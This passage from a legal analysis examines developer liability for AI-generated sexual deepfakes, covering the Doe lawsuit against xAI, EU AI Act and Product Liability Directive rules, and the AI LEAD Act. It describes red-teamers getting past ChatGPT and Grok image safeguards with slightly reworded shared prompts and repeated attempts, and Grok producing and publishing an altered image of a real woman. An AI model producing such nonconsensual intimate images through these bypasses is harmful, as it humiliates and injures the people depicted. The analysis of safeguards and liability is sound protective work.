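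Doe's design claim lists measures that she says other developers use, including removing sexual images from the training data, testing the system before release, filtering prompts, and checking each finished picture before anyone sees it. Her negligence claim relies on xAI's alleged failure to take the same measures. She also argues that xAI owed a duty of care to the people whose photographs Grok alters. The woman in the running example would find that duty the hardest point to establish. Doe's facts are better on this point because Grok published the picture from its own account, so xAI did more than fail to control a customer.

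The complaint overstates the effect of several of these measures when it alleges that the deepfakes "would never have been created" if xAI had used them. OpenAI and Google use such measures, and WIRED still got bikini deepfakes out of their systems with ordinary requests. xAI will probably cite that finding to argue that there was no industry standard for it to violate. But Doe only needs to show that a reasonable safeguard would probably have stopped her picture, and a filter should catch a plain request to undress someone much more easily than a disguised one.

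The manufacturing defect claim is weaker. Such a defect usually means that one item differs from its maker's design, like a cracked bottle, but Doe also alleges that Grok did what xAI programmed it to do. Her claim under California's publicity statute could be worth much more. Anyone whose likeness a company knowingly uses to sell a product can recover at least $750, so a class of 100,000 people could claim $75 million without proving individual losses. But she has to show that xAI used the pictures to sell Grok and didn't merely make them for users. Her best evidence is that Grok began answering such requests with a link to buy a subscription, but it started doing so only after it made the image of her.

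Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* lists further claims, including public nuisance, defamation and intentional infliction of emotional distress. xAI responded to Bloomberg's request for comment with an automatic email reading "Legacy Media Lies."

In court, xAI has focused on where and when the case should proceed. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that there are now four plaintiffs and that xAI wanted to move the case to Texas, because X's terms require users to sue there. xAI argued that three of the plaintiffs had accepted those terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use X. The fourth, who is not alleged to use X, says her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a child. xAI also asked to pause the case during related criminal proceedings. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake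 Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge refused both requests in September 2026. In July, by contrast, a New York judge had refused to delay the transfer of another woman's Grok case to Texas, according to Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). No published ruling in *Doe* appears to have decided whether xAI is liable.

### The bypass of June and July 2026

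In May 2026 Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, told OpenAI that it could make ChatGPT produce graphic sexual and violent images. Mindgard's researchers had slightly altered a prompt that people were already sharing widely as a joke. They received only an automated reply. They believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they got around the block easily.

OpenAI did more when the BBC contacted it in June. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, which reprints the BBC's report, quotes the company as saying it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt." Mindgard found that further small changes still produced disturbing pictures. The people in these pictures were not real, but Mindgard had previously made ChatGPT create nude deepfakes of real people. When OpenAI said it had fixed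 that problem too, the researchers showed the BBC a new image made by another method.

In July the researchers reported that the bypass also worked on Grok. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* gives mixed evidence. Mindgard supplied a video of the bypass working over the previous weekend, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Because a model can respond differently to the same prompt, these tests don't establish whether xAI had fixed the problem or whether a particular user could have got an image. xAI did not comment.

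### What notice changes

Every developer knows that some prompts will defeat its safeguards, but a report like Mindgard's identifies one that does. The company can then reproduce the failure and test a repair instead of searching an almost unlimited number of possible prompts. This makes the repair easier. The danger is also more certain, particularly if the prompt is already popular.

American law sometimes requires sellers to warn people about dangers discovered after a product is sold. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary written by judges, lawyers and scholars, this duty may apply if the risk is serious enough and the seller can identify and reach those who need the warning. That does little for victims of fake nudes, because the developer doesn't know whose photograph someone will upload next, and the person pictured could do very little with a warning. Telling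 users about the hole in the safeguard would do more harm than good, because it would alert them to the bypass.

A repair would help her, but the *Restatement* requires a recall only if the government orders one or the seller has already chosen to carry one out. California's standard jury instructions go further and allow a negligence claim if the manufacturer learned of the danger after the sale and a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled or modified the product.

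A company that runs its model on its own servers keeps control of it, so the ordinary duty to take reasonable care should be enough to require a repair. The rules on recalls matter more for models that people download. In a separate lawsuit about images of children, the plaintiffs have added Stability AI as a defendant, according to Lieff Cabraser, one of their law firms. They allege that the company released downloadable models without adequate safeguards and that others built "nudify" apps on them. This claim would be difficult to frame as a failure to repair, because even if Stability AI published a safer version, the makers of those apps would have good reason to keep the old one.

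The content of the notice also matters. Doe's report to X concerned one picture, which X could delete, and gave xAI little information about how to prevent the next one. Mindgard reported a bypass method. The BBC gave other developers notice that their systems might have the same weakness but withheld the prompt, so xAI would have had to ask Mindgard for it or work it out. By the time of the Axios report, xAI had a much weaker excuse for not testing Grok.

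A strict rule about notice could lead developers to stop reading reports so that they don't learn of problems. Negligence law discourages this by also counting what a company should have known, and an automatic reply is poor evidence of reasonable care. But a developer may receive thousands of reports, many of them vague, duplicated or wrong. It should have time to sort them, and it should deal with a prompt that creates fake nude images of real people before one that produces vulgar poems.

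An early, unsuccessful repair can also become evidence. The rule against using later improvements to prove negligence covers only improvements made after the person suing was hurt. Someone harmed in August by a variation of Mindgard's prompt could therefore use OpenAI's June changes to show that the company knew about the weakness and could do something about it.

### The cost of a fix and the expected harm

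Under the test the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the harm's size. Courts rarely have good enough figures to do the calculation, but the test helps show what the parties should be arguing about.

Suppose that 40 people will use the prompt in the running example between April and the end of June, each to make intimate images of a different woman, and that each woman's loss is valued at $50,000. The expected harm is $2 million. Suppose also that a fix costs $200,000, including the engineers' time and the inconvenience to people whose harmless requests the new filter blocks. The fix breaks even if it prevents 10% of the images. If it would prevent half of them, it avoids $1 million of harm and the developer is careless not to make it. If it would prevent only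 5%, because most users would quickly find another wording, it avoids $100,000 of harm and isn't worth making.

Mindgard's finding that small changes still worked is therefore relevant, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary users would have made those changes. Mindgard's researchers get past safeguards for a living. A man who copies a prompt from a forum may give up when it fails, or go back for a newer version. A court could order the developer to produce its logs, which should show which happens more often.

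### "A patch closes one wording"

Developers' best reply is that blocking a prompt stops only that prompt, so a duty to fix each one would require endless work without making anyone much safer. Government testing supports the claim that no safeguard is complete. The BBC reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that it could override the safeguards of every system it examined. This is a good answer to demands for perfect safeguards. The British MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court in London to make xAI adopt "effective and permanent technical measures" against sexualised images of her, according to The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, and a judge may reasonably question whether any developer could guarantee that such measures would be permanent.

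But the same evidence shows that some safeguards are much better than others. The AI Security Institute reported that its experts found a general bypass for one model's biological safeguards in about ten minutes, but needed more than seven hours for another model released six months later. In early 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested filters that check both the request and the answer for dangerous weapons information. The filters cut the success rate of its artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They needed about 24% more computing power and wrongly refused very few ordinary requests. Both results show that developers can block more than one wording at a time, but they concern text about weapons, so they don't show how well a filter would recognise a fake nude.

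With an image generator, a separate program can also examine the finished picture. Rewording a prompt may fool software that reads the prompt, but the picture looks much the same whatever words produced it. OpenAI says it already has several such checks, yet some of Mindgard's pictures got through. A jury would then have to decide whether OpenAI had set those checks carefully, which is a narrower question than whether any safeguard can be perfect.

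A developer can also limit repeated attempts without knowing what the next wording will be. Suppose an altered prompt works one time in twenty and each attempt is independent. A user who tries it twenty times has a 64% chance of getting at least one prohibited image. If the system suspends him after five refusals, his chance falls to 23%. Someone like Harwood, who allegedly opened several accounts under false names, could get around the limit, so the developer would also have to watch for new accounts that resemble the old one. The limit would also suspend some novelists and artists whose innocent requests the system had misclassified, but that seems tolerable if a person can review the suspension quickly and the requests involve photographs of real people.

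The developers' reply should therefore defeat a claim that they had to stop every variation, but not a claim that they did nothing for two months after receiving a working prompt. The reply is strongest if the company can show that it tested the report, blocked obvious variations and checked whether the block held.

### The user's crime

A developer that failed to fix a known bypass may still argue that the user's crime was a superseding cause. California's standard jury instructions make this hard to prove, because the developer must show that it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone would be likely to take advantage of the situation to commit this type of act. In the running example, the April report described a way around the nudity safeguard. A developer that had received that report would struggle to show that it could not reasonably have foreseen someone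 making a fake nude.

In *Collins v. Navistar* (2013), a California product liability case, a teenager threw a lump of concrete from an overpass. It went through a truck's windshield and badly injured the driver. An appeals court overturned a verdict for the truck's manufacturer. The court reasoned that objects hit windshields often enough for manufacturers to expect it, and that the teenager's crime did not make the danger unforeseeable.

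Developers will prefer *Modisette v. Apple* (2018). A driver using Apple's video-calling app FaceTime on a highway hit a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Apple had patented a way to lock drivers' phones but hadn't installed it. A California appeals court held that Apple owed the family no duty to install it, and that the link between the phone's design and the crash was too remote. One of the court's concerns was making phone companies responsible for every distracted driver.

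A court could extend that reasoning to AI companies with hundreds of millions of users. But Apple's phone only distracted a driver whose car did the damage, whereas an image generator makes the image that injures the woman. Apple also had no report that a specific flaw was letting people cause a certain kind of crash. *Modisette* therefore seems to help a developer more before it has notice of a bypass than afterwards.

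The type of harm still affects liability. If the user shows the fake nude to the woman's employer and she loses her job, her lost wages are a fairly predictable result of the image. If he uses it to persuade a jealous stranger to attack her, the developer has a much stronger argument against paying for the assault.

### Dividing $5 million with a criminal user

Suppose the woman has $1 million in economic losses, such as lost income and therapy costs, and $4 million in losses from distress and damage to her reputation. A jury assigns 70% of the blame to the user and 30% to the developer. Under California's rule for dividing damages, described earlier, a careless developer could owe the whole $1 million plus 30% of the $4 million, or $2.2 million.

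The user can't reduce his share in the same way. In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), a jury assigned 20% of the fault for a man's death to a sheriff's deputy who had intentionally used excessive force. The California Supreme Court held the deputy liable for all $8 million of the non-economic damages, because the rule that limits a defendant to his own percentage does not protect intentional wrongdoers. On this reasoning, the man who made the images would owe the full $5 million. But his intent doesn't increase the developer's share. In 1991 a California appeals court let a negligent bar pay only its own 20% of a customer's non-economic losses, even though a criminal had attacked the customer.

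Product liability can change the result if several companies supplied the product. California treats the businesses in one product's chain of supply as a single unit, so each is liable for their combined share. In the children's lawsuit against xAI, three Tennessee teenagers allege, according to Quartz, that the person who made sexual images of them used a separate app that had licensed Grok's model. If a jury assigned 20% of the blame to the developer and 10% to such an app, a developer liable for negligence would owe $1.8 million of the $5 million, but under strict liability it could owe $2.2 million. The user is not part of the chain, so neither company would have to cover his share of the non-economic loss.

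| Basis of the claim | Most that the developer could owe |
|---|---|
| Negligence in California, developer 30% to blame | $2.2 million |
| Strict liability in California, developer 30% to blame | $2.2 million |
| Negligence in California, developer 20% and app 10% to blame | $1.8 million |
| Strict liability in California, developer 20% and app 10% to blame | $2.2 million |
| Intentional wrong by the developer itself, in California | $5 million |
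| Negligence in a state where a party that fails to prevent an intentional wrong also owes the wrongdoer's share | $5 million |

The woman can't collect more than $5 million in total. The *Restatement* recommends the rule in the last row, and it makes sense for safeguards. A jury comparing a careless company with a man who deliberately humiliated someone will put most of the blame on him, even though the safeguard was meant to stop men like him. If the jury assigned him 90% of the blame, the developer's maximum in California would fall to $1.4 million.

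Many victims of fake nudes also have small economic losses. Doe missed five hours of work. If such a claimant lost $100 in wages and a jury valued her distress at $50,000, a developer with 30% of the blame would owe $15,100. She would have to get the other $35,000 from an X user she might never identify. Few lawyers would take that case on its own, which is one reason Doe wants to sue for a whole class.

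A developer that pays victims can try to recover the money from the user. Techdirt reports that xAI wants the court to make Harwood cover the cost of lawsuits by his victims because users promise to do so in xAI's terms. The current terms, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), cover claims "arising from or related to" a person's use of the service and apply Texas law. But Texas courts enforce a promise to cover a company's own negligence only if the contract expressly mentions that negligence, and this clause does not. If Harwood agreed to similar wording, xAI may have trouble making him pay for weaknesses in its safeguards.

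xAI must also show that its users agreed to the terms at all. In a privacy case in August 2026, a federal judge found that Grok's sign-up page and chat screen had not made them conspicuous enough to form a contract, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*. Even a valid promise is worth only what the user can pay, and his victims would be trying to collect from the same bank account.

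## The European Union's 2026 rules on developers

Two new sets of European Union rules for developers began to apply in December 2026. Since December 2, the AI Act has prohibited image generators that lack adequate safeguards against fake nudes and child abuse images. Regulators can enforce this prohibition before anyone is hurt, but victims receive none of the fines. The Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for some kinds of harm caused by defective software, if a company put the product on the market after December 9.

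### What Article 5 now prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices that the EU considers unacceptable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two in July. One concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The other concerns systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban has three branches and covers more than apps built to undress people, the only target named in the headline of the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

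One branch forbids companies to market a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. Another forbids them to market a general system if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and its design, training, capabilities or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The third forbids a "deployer," meaning a person or organisation that uses an AI system, to use any system for the purpose of making this material, regardless of its safeguards.

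The man in the running example probably escapes the ban on use, because the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Prosecutors would have to rely on national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise sexual deepfakes by June 2027, but only if the person who makes them also makes them public. The prompt author is not a deployer either, and he doesn't market an AI system, though he might be doing so if he built his prompt into an app and sold it.

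The ban also does not cover many of the pictures that made Grok notorious. The regulation's preamble limits intimate parts to the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and excludes partly nude pictures that show none of these. Jane Doe's picture, which put her in a revealing bikini, could easily fall outside the ban. But the ban applies to generating an image, so it would cover a system that made the running example's fake nudes even though the user kept them to himself.

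### Does a shared prompt make the outcome "reproducible"?

If the developer in the running example launches its generator in the EU in January 2027, and the prompt, the report and the images follow between March and June as before, is the generator illegal?

The Act does not define "reproducible." In ordinary speech, a result is reproducible if someone else can get it again by following the same steps, as people do when they copy a prompt from a forum. A result that nobody could repeat would not count. Retraining a downloaded model so that it stops refusing is probably a significant technical modification of the system, but pasting in a prompt is not a technical modification at all.

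Wide sharing is weak evidence that a prompt works, since PromptTrend found that very few shared prompts do. A regulator would have to test the prompt. If it worked only one time in twenty, the developer would argue that the result is not reproducible. That argument seems wrong if users can retry without limit, but it is more persuasive if the system suspends an account after a few refusals.

The preamble makes it hard for the developer to argue that the image results from the prompt and not from the system's design. According to the preamble, safeguards must take account of "known and reasonably foreseeable misuse," including foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification. That description fits jailbreak prompts almost exactly. A preamble cannot override the articles of an EU law, but courts use it to interpret them.

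A reproducible image does not make the generator illegal if the developer's safeguards were reasonable and adequate. The preamble's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art *and* demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A developer therefore can't defend a weak filter just by showing that its competitors' filters are equally weak. But "sufficiently reduce" is more lenient than the article's own wording, "reliably prevent", so developers will quote the preamble and regulators will quote the article.

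The Act also requires measures to correct "observed or reported misuse." In April, the researcher reported a way past the safeguard that perhaps nobody had misused yet. The preamble covers this case by calling for corrective measures after "observed or reported circumvention," as long as they are reasonable for the system and the way the company released it. A developer that runs the generator on its own servers, receives a working prompt and changes nothing for two months would have great difficulty showing that it complied. Its best defence is that the Act requires it to have a process for correcting misuse, and that one lost email does not mean there was no process. That defence would be plausible for an obscure prompt, but it is weaker here because the prompt was also popular on a public forum.

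| Situation in 2027 | Probable position under Article 5 |
|---|---|
| An app sold for undressing people in photographs, with no check on consent | Prohibited because of its purpose |
| A general generator with strong, tested filters, beaten by a prompt nobody had seen before | Allowed |
| The same generator two months after an ignored report of a working prompt | Probably prohibited |
| A generator that blocks the reported wording but not obvious variations | Open to dispute; depends on how far the fix reduced the risk |
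| A downloadable model that someone else retrains to remove its safeguards | The original developer is probably safe; whoever markets the new version may not be |

The Commission has not finished its guidance on these questions. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes that the February 2025 guidelines on Article 5 do not cover the new prohibitions. The Commission has drafted guidelines for them and is taking comments until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The final version would not bind the courts, but it could usefully specify how often a prompt has to work and how quickly a developer has to respond to a report.

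Developers with older systems may not be exempt. The law firm Paul, Weiss advised clients that the prohibited practices had to stop by December 2, and that providers of image, video and audio models should prioritize filtering training data, checking inputs and outputs, and moderating content.

### The fines

Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €1.4 billion. For small and medium-sized businesses, the Act instead uses whichever figure is *lower*, so a nudify site with a turnover of €10 million would owe at most €700,000, less than a month's revenue. The July regulation extended the lower cap to somewhat larger companies for other breaches of the Act, but not for this one.

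The Commission's AI Office has exclusive power over companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, and over AI built into very large online platforms. It would deal with OpenAI over ChatGPT's images and with Musk's companies over Grok on X. National authorities would deal with a company that built an app on someone else's model. The AI Office can order a company to fix its system, accept binding promises from it, and impose daily penalties if it doesn't comply. It can also take a system off the market, which could cost the developer of a popular generator more than any fine.

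The woman in the running example could complain to the authorities even though she never used the generator. But the fines the AI Office collects go into the EU's budget, not to her.

The ban may also be harder to enforce against small sites than against large developers. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that most of the biggest nudifier sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries on the day the ban began. It is too soon to call the ban a failure, but the sites' availability means a developer can still argue, for now, that a determined user would have found another tool.

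### Should a developer answer for a jailbreak?

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, supported the ban but wanted to limit it. In April 2026, before the EU had agreed on the final text, its paper *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) argued that nobody can guarantee that users won't get past a safeguard, and that users discuss new methods in forums. AlgorithmWatch therefore wanted the law to punish only companies without adequate safeguards. If someone else builds an application on a model and removes its protections, AlgorithmWatch would hold that person responsible and not the model's original provider.

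The proposal called for companies to review their safeguards continuously and give users a way to report weaknesses. Companies would also have to obtain real people's consent before depicting them, with exceptions for art and satire. The final text follows much of the proposal but doesn't require every general image generator to collect consent.

One of their suggestions is difficult to apply to shared prompts. They said that the law should not ban systems that people can bypass "only with considerable effort," but did not say whose effort counts. An expert may spend three weeks finding a prompt that works, and 10,000 people can then copy it in three seconds. Before the prompt is published, it makes sense to count the expert's effort, because a safeguard that took three weeks to beat was probably a good one. Once the prompt is on a popular forum, the copier's effort matters more. The final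 text avoids the problem by using technical modification as the test, since neither the expert nor the copier has made one.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, opposed the whole July regulation because it also delayed and weakened other parts of the AI Act. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper that AlgorithmWatch also signed, says companies should not be liable "simply because a general-purpose system can technically be jailbroken." It accepts that the final wording is meant to avoid this, but remains cautious. It also warns that the ban could lead companies to block consensual sexual expression, health information and security testing, and criticises legislators for rushing the ban through in a package meant to simplify the law.

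The concern about blocking too much is reasonable. The ban exempts pictures made with consent, but a general image generator usually can't tell whether the person in a photograph has agreed, so a cautious company will refuse all nude images of anyone who looks real. Some adults will lose a lawful use of the product. That loss seems acceptable for nude images of identifiable people, since most of those adults have other ways to make them and a victim can't undo a fake. It would be much less acceptable if the filters also blocked breast cancer leaflets. According to the preamble, medical applications are outside the ban when the person consents, which may reassure developers a little.

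Researchers can complain more specifically that the preamble mentions testing a system for child abuse images as a possible lawful use, depending on national law, but gives no similar assurance about intimate images of adults. A testing company can and should use pictures of consenting volunteers or invented people, but those tests may miss a weakness that affects photographs of celebrities, whose faces a model has already learned.

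On a stricter reading of the ban, a publicly available prompt that still works would be enough to show that the safeguards are inadequate. The words "reliably prevent" give this reading some support. It also puts the burden on the developer, which can test popular prompts on its own system daily, rather than on the women in the photographs, who can do nothing to prevent the misuse. And it would stop companies from answering every complaint by listing their safeguards.

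Taken literally, however, it would outlaw every general image generator, because the UK's AI Security Institute could override the safeguards of every system it examined. The legislators can't have intended that, because they wrote a separate branch for general systems with adequate safeguards. A better reading is that a developer must give an explanation when a public prompt defeats its safeguards. The company should be able to show when it learned of the prompt, what it tried and whether that helped. If it has no good answer after two months, a fine would be fair. That result is consistent with EDRi's objection, because the developer would be fined for ignoring the jailbreak.

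### Software as a defective product

A fine would not compensate the woman in the images, so she would turn to the Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that still governs products marketed before that date. A developer that launched its generator in 2025 could therefore remain under the old rules until it changes the product substantially. A new underlying model might count as a substantial change, but a routine filter adjustment probably wouldn't.

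Under the 1985 law, lawyers argued about whether software was a product. Article 4 of the new directive defines it as one, and according to the preamble this includes software used over the internet. The preamble also treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. OpenAI may persuade a Californian court that ChatGPT is a service, but that argument won't exempt it from the directive. Article 2 does exempt free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

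Developers can still point out that, according to the preamble, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper column that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The developer could argue that a fake nude is likewise only content. The woman's answer is that the software itself was unsafe because its safeguard failed to stop a foreseeable type of image. That seems right, though a court might decide differently if her complaint were about a false statement a chatbot had written.

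Under Article 5 of the directive, any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product has a right to compensation. She does not have to prove that the developer was careless or that it owed a duty to strangers, which would be the hardest part of her negligence claim in the United States.

She does have to show a defect. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use. The preamble says this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as misuse by a child or by an operator who loses concentration. The developer would argue that a man who deliberately makes fake nudes of a former colleague is clearly misusing the product unreasonably.

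That argument is a good one, but the claimant can answer it. If the generator breached the AI Act's ban, it lacked the safety that EU law requires, and the ban expressly takes account of misuse and circumvention. Under Article 10 of the directive, courts must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the damage the claimant suffered. The July regulation gives serious and lasting psychological harm as one reason for the ban. The ban appears to be a "product safety requirement," though a developer may dispute this and no court has yet had a chance to decide.

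Article 7 also refers to safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. These may help less than they seem to, because cybersecurity usually means protecting a system and its users from intruders, while the nudity safeguard protects other people from the user.

### The missing update

Manufacturers normally have a defence under Article 11 if the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. A developer could argue that its generator was safe in January and became unsafe in March, when someone invented the prompt. But the defence doesn't apply if the defect results from something within the manufacturer's control, including software or a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. A company that runs the generator on its own servers clearly has that control. The directive doesn't require the company to issue updates, but the company may have to pay compensation if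 it fails to issue them.

Liability is less clear for a model that people download. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a developer that could have published a safer version may be liable for not doing so. If it did publish one but the owner never installed it, the preamble suggests that the developer should not be liable for the old copy.

Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Member states can choose not to allow it. It might protect the developer against a completely new technique. It would fail after the April report, and it would already be weak in March, because the court would consider the knowledge accessible to the industry, not only what this company had noticed.

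### Proof

The developer has most of the evidence about how its safeguard performed. Under Article 9, if the woman presents enough to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. She would want its logs, the researcher's report and its test results. If the developer refuses, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product is defective.

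Courts must also presume a causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. Psychological injury from a fake nude seems typical of a broken nudity safeguard. If the case is still too technically complex for the claimant to prove, a court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. For example, it might produce messages in which the user says he had already made similar pictures elsewhere. It could not rely only on the general availability of nudify apps, or the presumption would have little effect.

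### Which of the woman's losses count

The directive's list of damage in Article 6 is its biggest weakness for victims of fake nudes. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health." A victim's depression or post-traumatic stress counts if a doctor diagnoses it and the images caused it, but humiliation and anger without illness do not, since the preamble says that a breach of privacy does not by itself create liability under the directive.

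| Her loss | Does it count under the directive? |
|---|---|
| €6,000 for treating a diagnosed psychological illness | Yes |
| €14,000 in wages lost because she was too ill to work | Yes |
| €30,000 for her suffering from the illness | Yes, if national law compensates for it |
| €25,000 from a client who saw the images and left | Probably not, because the illness didn't cause this loss |
| Humiliation or damage to her reputation without an illness | No |

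In this example she could recover up to €50,000 of her €75,000. She would have to claim the rest under other laws, such as national rules on privacy and a person's image, which the directive and the AI Act both leave in place. Data protection law may also help, because it compensates people for distress without requiring an illness, but she would need to show that the developer was responsible for how its system processed her photograph. In 2022 the Commission proposed another directive that would have made fault easier to prove in claims about AI, and might have helped with such losses. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

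### Full liability and the right to recover from the user

Under Article 13, if a defect and a user's act both cause someone else's injury, the user's part does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a product's cybersecurity weakness. A developer could still argue that the user was the *only* cause, since the directive leaves much of the law of causation to national courts. But the example makes it hard to argue that a deliberate wrongdoer always breaks the chain of causation.

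The developer can then try to recover money from the user under national law. Article 14 separately allows claims between companies liable for the same damage, such as a model's developer and the maker of an app built on it. Suppose the woman's recoverable losses are €100,000, a court would blame the user for 70% of them, and he has only €20,000.

| Rule | The user pays | The developer bears | The woman receives |
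|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | €20,000 | €30,000 | €50,000 |
| The developer pays in full and recovers what it can from the user | €20,000 | €80,000 | €100,000 |

The user pays the same amount under both rules, but the rules differ in who bears the risk that he can't pay or that nobody can find him. California's division of damages puts part of that risk on the victim, while the European rule puts all of it on the developer, which can insure against it or raise its prices.

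Developers may reasonably complain that €80,000 is far more than a 30% share. The rule is easier to defend if courts examine carefully whether the product was defective, so that a company with good safeguards owes nothing. If courts treated every successful jailbreak as proof of a defect, full liability would make developers pay for almost all the harm their users caused.

A user who bypasses a safeguard and hurts himself may recover less, or nothing, because Article 13 allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault. A European company facing a case like *Raine* could therefore still raise the user's conduct in its defence, but Article 15 prevents it from using its terms of service to exclude liability.

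### Duties on the most capable models

The Article 5 ban covers sexual images, not jailbreaks that produce malware or help with a biological weapon. For those, the AI Act places separate duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk." A model is presumed to pose such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations, a threshold aimed at the most capable models.

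Under Article 55, the makers of these models must carry out and document adversarial testing, which includes trying to get past the safeguards. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model's cybersecurity. According to the Act's preamble, this protection should consider the circumvention of safety measures. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 is more explicit, and companies that sign it promise safeguards that can withstand pressure such as jailbreaking. The code focuses on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

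These duties began in August 2025, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 55 does not give victims a right to compensation. But a company that has to document its adversarial testing will have records of which attacks worked and when. A claimant with a plausible case under the Product Liability Directive can ask a court to order the company to disclose those records.

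## American proposals to shift or limit developers' liability

Under the new European rules, a developer with a defective safeguard must also cover damages that a user can't pay. The United States has no federal rule on that question, and the proposals before Congress and the states conflict. Some would make developers easier to sue, while others would protect developers that publish their safety plans or whose systems someone else used to commit a crime. Hardly any of the proposals seem to have been written with shared jailbreak prompts in mind, so a developer's liability often depends on a definition meant for another purpose.

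### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, addresses misuse more directly than the other proposals. It would let people sue an AI developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. They could also sue, without proving carelessness, over a defective product that is unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner." In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, Durbin argues that letting victims sue will force companies to design for safety.

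The words "or misused" would help the woman in the running example because a developer would struggle to argue that a jailbreak was unforeseeable, as in *Raine*. She would not need to have been the developer's customer. The bill's definition of harm also includes reputational injury and emotional distress, so she could claim for losses that the European directive does not cover.

She would have trouble showing that the product was defective "at the time of sale or distribution," as the bill requires, because the developer would say that it launched the generator before anyone had written the prompt. She could answer that the safeguard was just as weak at launch and that the prompt's author only discovered the weakness. She could also argue that each use of an online generator is a new distribution, but the bill doesn't settle that. The bill also doesn't create a duty to repair a product after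 sale, so the report the developer ignored in April might count for less than it does under California's negligence law.

The user would be liable too, because the bill's definition of a "deployer" includes someone who uses an AI system for personal purposes, and a deployer who intentionally misuses the system is liable for the resulting harm. The prompt's author would probably not be liable, since his text contains no AI system and he did not use it on her photograph. The developer has a defence if the sole cause of the harm was a "substantial modification", meaning a deliberate change to the product that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. As with the similar test in the European ban, retraining a downloaded model might qualify, but pasting in a prompt would not.

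The bill's rule for dividing damages is confusing. If both developer and deployer contributed to the harm, each is "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused. Joint and several liability normally means that each owes the whole sum, but liability for a portion would limit each to its own share. In the earlier example of a $5 million loss with 30% of the blame on the developer, the developer would owe $1.5 million if "portion" governs, less than the $2.2 million it could owe under California's present rule. The plaintiff could probably still bring her California claims, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict and lets states provide stronger protections.

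Its insolvency rule also shifts liability in the wrong direction for jailbreak cases. A court may make the deployer pay an insolvent developer's share, but nothing makes the developer pay an insolvent user's share. Because "deployer" includes personal users, a person who innocently used a bankrupt company's chatbot could in theory have to pay for the chatbot's defects, though the sponsors presumably had businesses in mind.

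If passed, the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed afterwards, even over earlier harm. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still lists it as introduced. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### Is a jailbroken output an "unintended action"?

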